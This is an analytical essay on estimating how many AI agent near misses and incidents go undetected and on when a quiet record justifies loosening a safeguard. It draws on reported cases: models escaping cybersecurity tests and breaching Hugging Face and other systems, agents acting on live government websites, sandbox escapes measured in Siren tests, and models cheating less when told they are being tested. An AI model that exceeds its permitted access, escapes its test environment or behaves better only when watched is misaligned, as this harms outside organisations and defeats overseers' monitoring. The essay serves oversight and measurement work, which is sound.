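The calculation assumes that monitoring is as likely to find a near miss that users report as one that they don't. This often fails because some near misses are obvious to everyone. In the following example, each channel finds half of the obvious ones, while monitoring finds a sixth of the subtle ones and users report an eighth:

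| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| Monitoring finds | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Users report | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Both find | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Two-channel estimate | 40 | 240 | 200 |

The combined figures are the same as before, but the true total is 280. The overlap is mostly obvious near misses, which makes monitoring look better than it is. Estimating the two types separately gives the correct total, but only if the company knows which features make a near miss obvious.

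Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the true total is 200 and users don't report 10 of the 15 shared near misses because the monitor has already displayed a warning. The company then has 40 user reports and an overlap of 5, which gives an estimate of 480. Poor matching has a similar effect. If all 15 are in both lists but the company matches only 10 of them, the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

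Some near misses may not be detectable through either channel. If the agent deletes a folder that nobody opens again, and the monitor doesn't log that kind of deletion, the event can't appear in either list. The estimate leaves out all such events.

### Testing detection with planted events

A company can measure its monitor's detection rate by staging near misses. In the example with 280 near misses, the monitor finds 60, or 21%. Suppose the company stages another 200 on disposable machines, with the same mixture of obvious and subtle cases, and the monitor finds 43 of them. The measured detection rate is 21.5%, which implies that the original total was 60/0.215, or about 279. Uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of about 220 to 380.

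This method doesn't require a second channel, but the planted events have to resemble real ones. If all 200 planted events were obvious, the monitor would find about half of them, and the company would estimate a total of only 120. Testers tend to plant the kinds of near miss they have already imagined, which are probably easier to detect than the ones they haven't.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, which let it test its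 detection against the four known incidents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and the process found all four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but limited evidence. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also unusually similar, since they all came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them before the wider search began. Planting a larger and more varied set of incidents would test the search more thoroughly.

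The missed transcripts also show that a monitor can fail because it never checks the right place. Planted events reveal this failure only if testers put some of them where nobody expects the monitor to find anything.

### How an incident reaches a public database

Public databases are the main source of figures on AI incidents across companies. An incident usually has to pass through five stages before it enters one:

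1. Someone notices that something went wrong.
2. They realise that an AI system was involved.
3. They tell someone outside the organisation.
4. A news outlet covers the event, or someone submits it to the database.
5. An editor or a program decides that it fits the database's definition.

If half of the incidents that reached each of the five stages passed it, only 1 in 32 would enter the database. If everyone who knew about an incident then started to disclose it, the number of entries would double even though the systems were no more dangerous.

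Automatic monitoring fails to detect many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors may miss a larger share, because that figure excludes incidents that nobody noticed.

People who notice a problem often tell only the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. A developer whose model runs inside another company's coding tool may therefore never hear about the tool's near misses.

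The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions and includes events that nearly caused harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds incidents by monitoring news reports and defines an incident as requiring actual harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases that rely on the news contain too many dramatic events reported in English and too few gradual or widespread harms. News reports rarely cover near misses such as the loss of a folder that someone then restored from a backup.

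Even counting database entries can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, three of which described safety tests. The 2024 entries covered one case each, but the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total because some summarised very large numbers of conversations.

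Mengesha and colleagues estimate changes in harm and exposure separately, then compare them. The comparison cancels out a constant reporting bias, but not a change in reporting. Suppose the coding agent's use grows by 10% in the year when near misses fall from 1,000 to 500 and reports rise from 200 to 250. The true trend would be "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while each use becomes safer, but an analyst relying on the reports would classify it as "escalating", the framework's most urgent category. The framework lets analysts decline to classify a trend when the evidence is too weak, which would be the right choice if they didn't know how reporting had changed.

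### What companies have to report

Most laws on AI incidents apply only after someone has suffered harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the United States has no general law requiring companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm. Companies do have to tell investors about cybersecurity incidents that matter to the business, and state laws require them to notify people whose personal data has leaked.

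Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, summarise the rules specific to AI as they stood on 30 November. Together with Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of the legal definitions, their account gives this picture:

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Are near misses covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only certain kinds of deception by a model |
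| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | No |

California's exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Fischer and Presta say no case of an AI system breaking out of its test environment has clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident.

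In October, a White House task force said that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force described this as mandatory but named no penalties or means of enforcement. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that does cover near misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance applies to AI agents in training and evaluation. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

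The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Existing rules also focus on the developers of the most advanced models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were in circulation by early 2026, and calls for independent reporting that also covers agents and openly available models.

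### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission around late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The company had detected these near misses, so better detection alone would not have prevented the breach.

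Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, saying in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that it didn't know which model the agent used (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July. Both companies' security teams had detected the activity, according to OpenAI's account as summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. An analyst who compared the two companies' records before 21 July could easily have counted one incident as two, and this matching error inflates a two-channel estimate.

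The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. OpenAI reported on 26 August that its agents had also accessed a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account on a third service. An analyst could therefore count one escape, at least three affected organisations or users, or more than 17,000 events. Sidhu and colleagues describe when one AI incident ends and another begins as an unsolved problem.

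California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether EU law required the notification. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta say the answer is unclear, because the breach caused no death, injury or other harm that obviously fits the Act's definition. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

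After the breach, other developers searched their own records and, as Matias and Zhang note, quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. The jump in known incidents that summer is therefore poor evidence that such incidents were becoming more common. At least one, Anthropic's case from January, happened six months before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face had a reason to look.

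### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October, Anthropic published further cases that it considered much less serious than the four cybersecurity incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories, including sending a sensitive form through a real website and getting around restrictions on access to data. The company said the cases had minimal real-world effects. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

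One model submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

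Most of the delay in the police case came before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have shortened that part. Other delays came after discovery. Fischer and Presta report that one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and that OpenAI waited a month before notifying the government through a general public email inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

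Delays like these make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a quarter of incidents, on average, become public within two months. If five incidents from October are public by December, the eventual total for October will probably be about 20. An analyst who compares October's five with the 15 now known from May would see a steep fall that may not have happened. Recording when each incident happened, was discovered and became public would let analysts estimate the usual delay and correct for it.

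### Voluntary channels or stronger rules

AI companies and some of their critics disagree about whether near-miss reporting should be compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near misses should generally be reported through voluntary channels. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepts formal reporting of precisely defined incidents to governments, but warns that broader requirements could bury important reports under trivial ones. It also expects companies to share less with one another if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

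The concern about volume is reasonable. At 400 near misses per million tasks, an agent that handles a billion tasks a day would have 400,000 near misses a day, far more than any agency could investigate. The evidence that voluntary sharing works is weaker. The Forum says that its members' 2025 agreement to share information has led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't describe them. Its members have so far shared information only with one another, so outsiders can't use the arrangement to learn how often near misses happen.

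*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, argues that near-miss reporting should be mandatory. It notes that the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It also recommends covering incidents in training, testing and internal use, where the Hugging Face breach began. Its other recommendations are independent investigations of serious near misses, better ways to identify which agent was responsible, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

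Data breach laws give some support to mandatory reporting, provided that lawmakers define the rules carefully. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. These requirements reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies became more careful. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

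Aviation combines the two approaches. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, while pilots and other staff can voluntarily report near misses to an agency that doesn't regulate them. This protects employees, including those whose employers would rather say nothing, whereas the Forum's arrangement lets each company decide what to share. AI regulators could require companies to report the most serious near misses individually and the rest as totals. Companies would also need to publish how many tasks their agents had handled and what share of planted near misses their monitors had found, because the totals alone wouldn't show whether near misses were becoming less common.

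## Deciding whether a quiet record justifies loosening a safeguard

Suppose a filter has blocked a coding agent's deletion commands for a year, and no user has lost data. Users complain that the filter slows them down, so the operator is considering removing it. There may have been no data loss because the filter stopped many harmful deletions, or because there were hardly any to stop.

### Two explanations for the same record

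The filter blocks 10,000 deletions a month. If 1% of them would have destroyed something valuable, the filter prevents 100 losses a month. If none of them would have, it prevents none. In both cases, the record will contain no losses while the filter stays on. By Bayes' theorem, such a record doesn't change the odds between the two possibilities, however long it is.

The US Supreme Court divided over a similar problem in 2013. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of racial discrimination in voting to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their voting procedures. The Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. The majority held that such requirements must be justified by "current burdens and needs" (National Constitution Center, *Shelby County v. Holder*). Justice Ginsburg's dissent compared ending preclearance to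 "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet" (Ginsburg 2013, *Shelby County v. Holder*).

AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* alludes to a joke about the opposite mistake, in which a man snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and takes their absence as proof that it works. Unlike someone under an umbrella who can see the rain, he has no sign of the danger he is guarding against. Ginsburg's evidence of danger was the discrimination that preclearance had caught. Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting* puts this at more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in 22 years, or more than one a week.

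Those cases show that the danger persisted, but they don't show how much harm would have followed without preclearance, because voters could still have sued over discriminatory rules. Shapiro (2013) defends the ruling in *Shelby County v. Holder* and rejects the idea that it left racial minorities disenfranchised.

### When Florida relaxed its helmet law

Removing a safeguard can show what it was preventing. Florida required all motorcyclists to wear helmets until July 2000, when it exempted riders aged 21 and over with at least $10,000 of medical insurance. The share of riders observed wearing helmets fell from nearly 100% to 53%. According to a federal study reported in The Washington Times (2005), 515 motorcyclists were killed from 1997 to 1999 and 933 in the three years after the change, an increase of 81%.

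O'Keeffe, Dearwater and colleagues, in *Increased fatalities after motorcycle helmet law repeal*, note that the number of riders in the United States had also risen sharply, which could itself increase deaths. Kyrychenko and McCartt (2006), in *Florida's weakened motorcycle helmet law*, therefore compared deaths per crash involvement, which rose by 26%, from 30.8 per 1,000 in 1998–99 to 38.8 in 2001–02. If the same increase applied over the slightly different years of the federal study, crash involvements must have risen by about 44%, because 1.26 × 1.44 = 1.81. The rise in crashes would then account for more of the increase in deaths than the greater danger of each crash.

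The figures also give a rough estimate of how much helmets help. If 53% of the riders in crashes after the change wore helmets, and those riders died at the old rate of 30.8 per 1,000, the others must have died at about 48 per 1,000 to bring the average to 38.8. Helmets would then cut the risk of death in a crash by about 36%. Before the change, hardly anyone rode without a helmet, so Florida had few crashes involving riders without helmets from which to estimate this.

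A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as faster motorcycles or less complete crash reports. But it does show that operators should check for effects outside the group they exempt. Riders under 21 still had to wear helmets, but their deaths nearly tripled, and 45% of those killed weren't wearing helmets. Police may have found the law harder to enforce once most adults were exempt.

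### Mistaking survival for safety

People can also become less careful without any formal decision to loosen a safeguard. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge a danger after escaping it by luck. In the first study, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission had failed.

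In further experiments, people chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often, because the situation felt less dangerous to them. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from the risk a person would calculate.

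A near miss can justify some reassurance, but usually not much. Suppose an engineer thinks a fault is equally likely to have a 5% or a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it occurs, an average of 12.5%. After three harmless occurrences, Bayes' theorem lowers that average only to 10.6%. If the engineer already knew the exact probability, the harmless occurrences would not lower it at all.

The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident log that records "no data lost" can therefore encourage more risk-taking than one that records "the user happened to have a backup".

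Foam insulation sometimes broke off the external fuel tank of NASA's space shuttle during launch, which the design requirements did not allow. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers came to accept the foam loss as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights. In January 2003, foam from the tank struck Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

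The Washington Times (2003) reports that investigators found bipod foam had come off on at least seven of 70 filmed launches. NASA had known of only four cases in which the foam came off and hit a shuttle. Steven Wallace, a member of the investigation board, said NASA may have come to ignore the problem because it had never led to a disaster.

The shuttle had flown 113 times, but only the flights that lost foam gave evidence about whether losing it was dangerous. Even seven harmless losses would have shown only that the chance of disaster was below about 35% per loss, with 95% confidence. If the foam also came off on a tenth of the 43 unfilmed flights, there were about 11 losses in all, and even if all 11 had been harmless, the upper bound would have been 24%.

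### The cost of keeping a safeguard forever

If an operator treats every loss as proof that the filter is needed and every quiet month as proof that it works, no result can count against the filter. Some safeguards are unnecessary, and even useful ones have drawbacks.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's own results. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, even though the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

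An operator can compare such burdens with the harm that a safeguard prevents. Suppose each blocked deletion takes two minutes of a user's time and each data loss would take five hours. The filter's 10,000 blocks a month then take 333 hours, as much time as about 67 losses. Keeping the filter is worthwhile if more than 0.67% of the deletions it blocks would destroy something valuable. This comparison works for losses that people can repair or compensate, but it is a poor guide when a single failure could be catastrophic.

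A safeguard can also include conditions for lifting it. Ginsburg noted in her dissent that places could leave preclearance after showing ten years of compliance with the Act, and that nearly 200 had done so. The majority objected to the law's criteria for covering places in the first place.

### What would differ between the explanations

Before loosening the filter, the operator should write down what each explanation predicts, as in this example:

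| Evidence | If the filter prevents many losses | If there is little to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Folders in blocked deletions | Some contain current work | Nearly all contain temporary files |
| Blocked commands replayed on copied disks | Some destroy current work | Hardly any do |
| Similar users without the filter | They lose more data | They lose about as much |
| A random sample of deletions let through | Some cause losses | Hardly any do |

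The first two rows don't put any user's files at risk, so the operator can start there. The third requires care, because people who turn a filter off may also be the ones who keep good backups.

A safeguard may block fewer requests because it raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more dangerous requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that the new version has fewer false alarms. Checking this requires testing both versions on requests already known to be dangerous.

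Experts with access to the same model can disagree about what caused an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AISI, which both investigated the model's attacks on real people, disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are better training and the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, the improvement may disappear in real use.

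A simple experiment can help separate these explanations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Better training alone wouldn't explain why one added sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating so much. The result comes from a single environment, though, and peralice calls it very tentative.

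### Testing with the safeguard weakened

A tester can weaken a safeguard in a place where failures can't affect anyone. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Siren, which gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that these sandboxes sit inside a hardened outer one, and that the models run without the safeguards that Anthropic's products use.

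Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's November tests, which ran in a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. At those rates, 1,000 scenarios would yield 390 cases to study from Mythos 5 but 31 from Mythos 5.2, and the margin of error would grow from about 8% of the measured rate to about 35%. Collecting 390 cases from Mythos 5.2 would take about 12,600 scenarios.

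Milder behaviour remains common enough to study. The newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios. These cases don't always lead to misuse, so testers can use them to investigate what makes a model stop.

Siren also shows why a tester needs results with the safeguards off. On a stricter measure, which counts only unjustified use of outside resources, 杨 gives these rates:

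| Model | Without added safeguards | With three safeguards combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 0.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 0.6–1.6% | 0% |

With the safeguards on, all these models look almost equally safe. Removing them would make Mythos 5's rate about 260 times as high but raise the newer models' rates by less than two percentage points. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better, and it warns that rates from these scenarios are not probabilities of harm in real use.

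The outer barrier has to stay in place during such tests. In the AISI incident, the testers had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs affected real people or organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

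### Loosening in steps

If the contained tests show little danger, the operator can let through a small random sample of the real deletions the filter would have blocked. Suppose 300 go through in the first month and none causes a loss. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is 3/300, or 1%. Removing the filter could still cause up to 100 losses a month, which is above the 67 a month at which the filter becomes worth keeping.

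Those 300 deletions are still much more informative than the quiet year. If 1% of the blocked deletions were harmful, a random sample of 300 would have only a 4.9% chance of containing none of them. The clean trial therefore raises the odds that no blocked deletions are harmful, rather than 1% of them, by a factor of about 20.

The operator can use each month's bound to choose the size of the next step. Multiplying the number of deletions by the current bound gives the largest average number of losses that the earlier evidence allows:

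| Month | Deletions let through | Losses allowed by the earlier bound | New bound if no losses occur | Monthly losses at that bound without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | No earlier bound | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.23% | 23 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 7 | 0.07% | 7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 7 | 0.02% | 2 |

Each step can be about three times as large as all earlier steps combined without allowing more than about ten losses. The first step has no such limit, so the contained tests should come before it, and the operator should back up the affected folders.

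The sample has to be random. If the operator chose the 300 deletions that looked safest, the 1% bound would apply only to deletions like those. Each step also has to last long enough for users to notice what is missing. If they discover only half of their losses within a month, 300 deletions with no losses reported in that time support a bound of 2%, not 1%.

### Fixing the stopping rule beforehand

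An operator who wants to remove the filter will be tempted to explain away a loss. Suppose the true loss rate is 1%, and the operator restarts the 300-deletion trial after each failure, blaming the losses on a problem that has since been fixed. The chance of seeing no losses in a single trial is 4.9%, but the chance of getting at least one clean trial in five is 22%. The operator should decide in advance which losses count, how many will end the trial, and who can order a restart. A real repair may justify a new trial, but the old losses should stay on the record.

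Restoring the filter after the first loss makes sense when one loss would be very serious, but it can be too strict when losses are less serious. If 0.1% of blocked deletions are harmful, removing the filter would cause about 10 losses a month, which would take up 50 hours of users' time, but it would save them 333 hours. There is a 99% chance of at least one loss in the first three months, so following this rule would almost always bring back a filter that takes more of users' time than it saves.

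A better rule for this example would allow up to three losses in the first 1,300 deletions. With three losses, the 95% upper bound is 0.60%, just below the filter's break-even rate of 0.67%. A loss rate of 0.1% would pass this test about 96% of the time, and a rate of 1% about one time in 1,000.

Even after allowing every deletion, the operator can keep the filter running to record which ones it would have blocked. The operator could then compare the losses from those deletions with the losses from the others. If a new version of the agent began to lose more data, the operator could let the filter block deletions again immediately.
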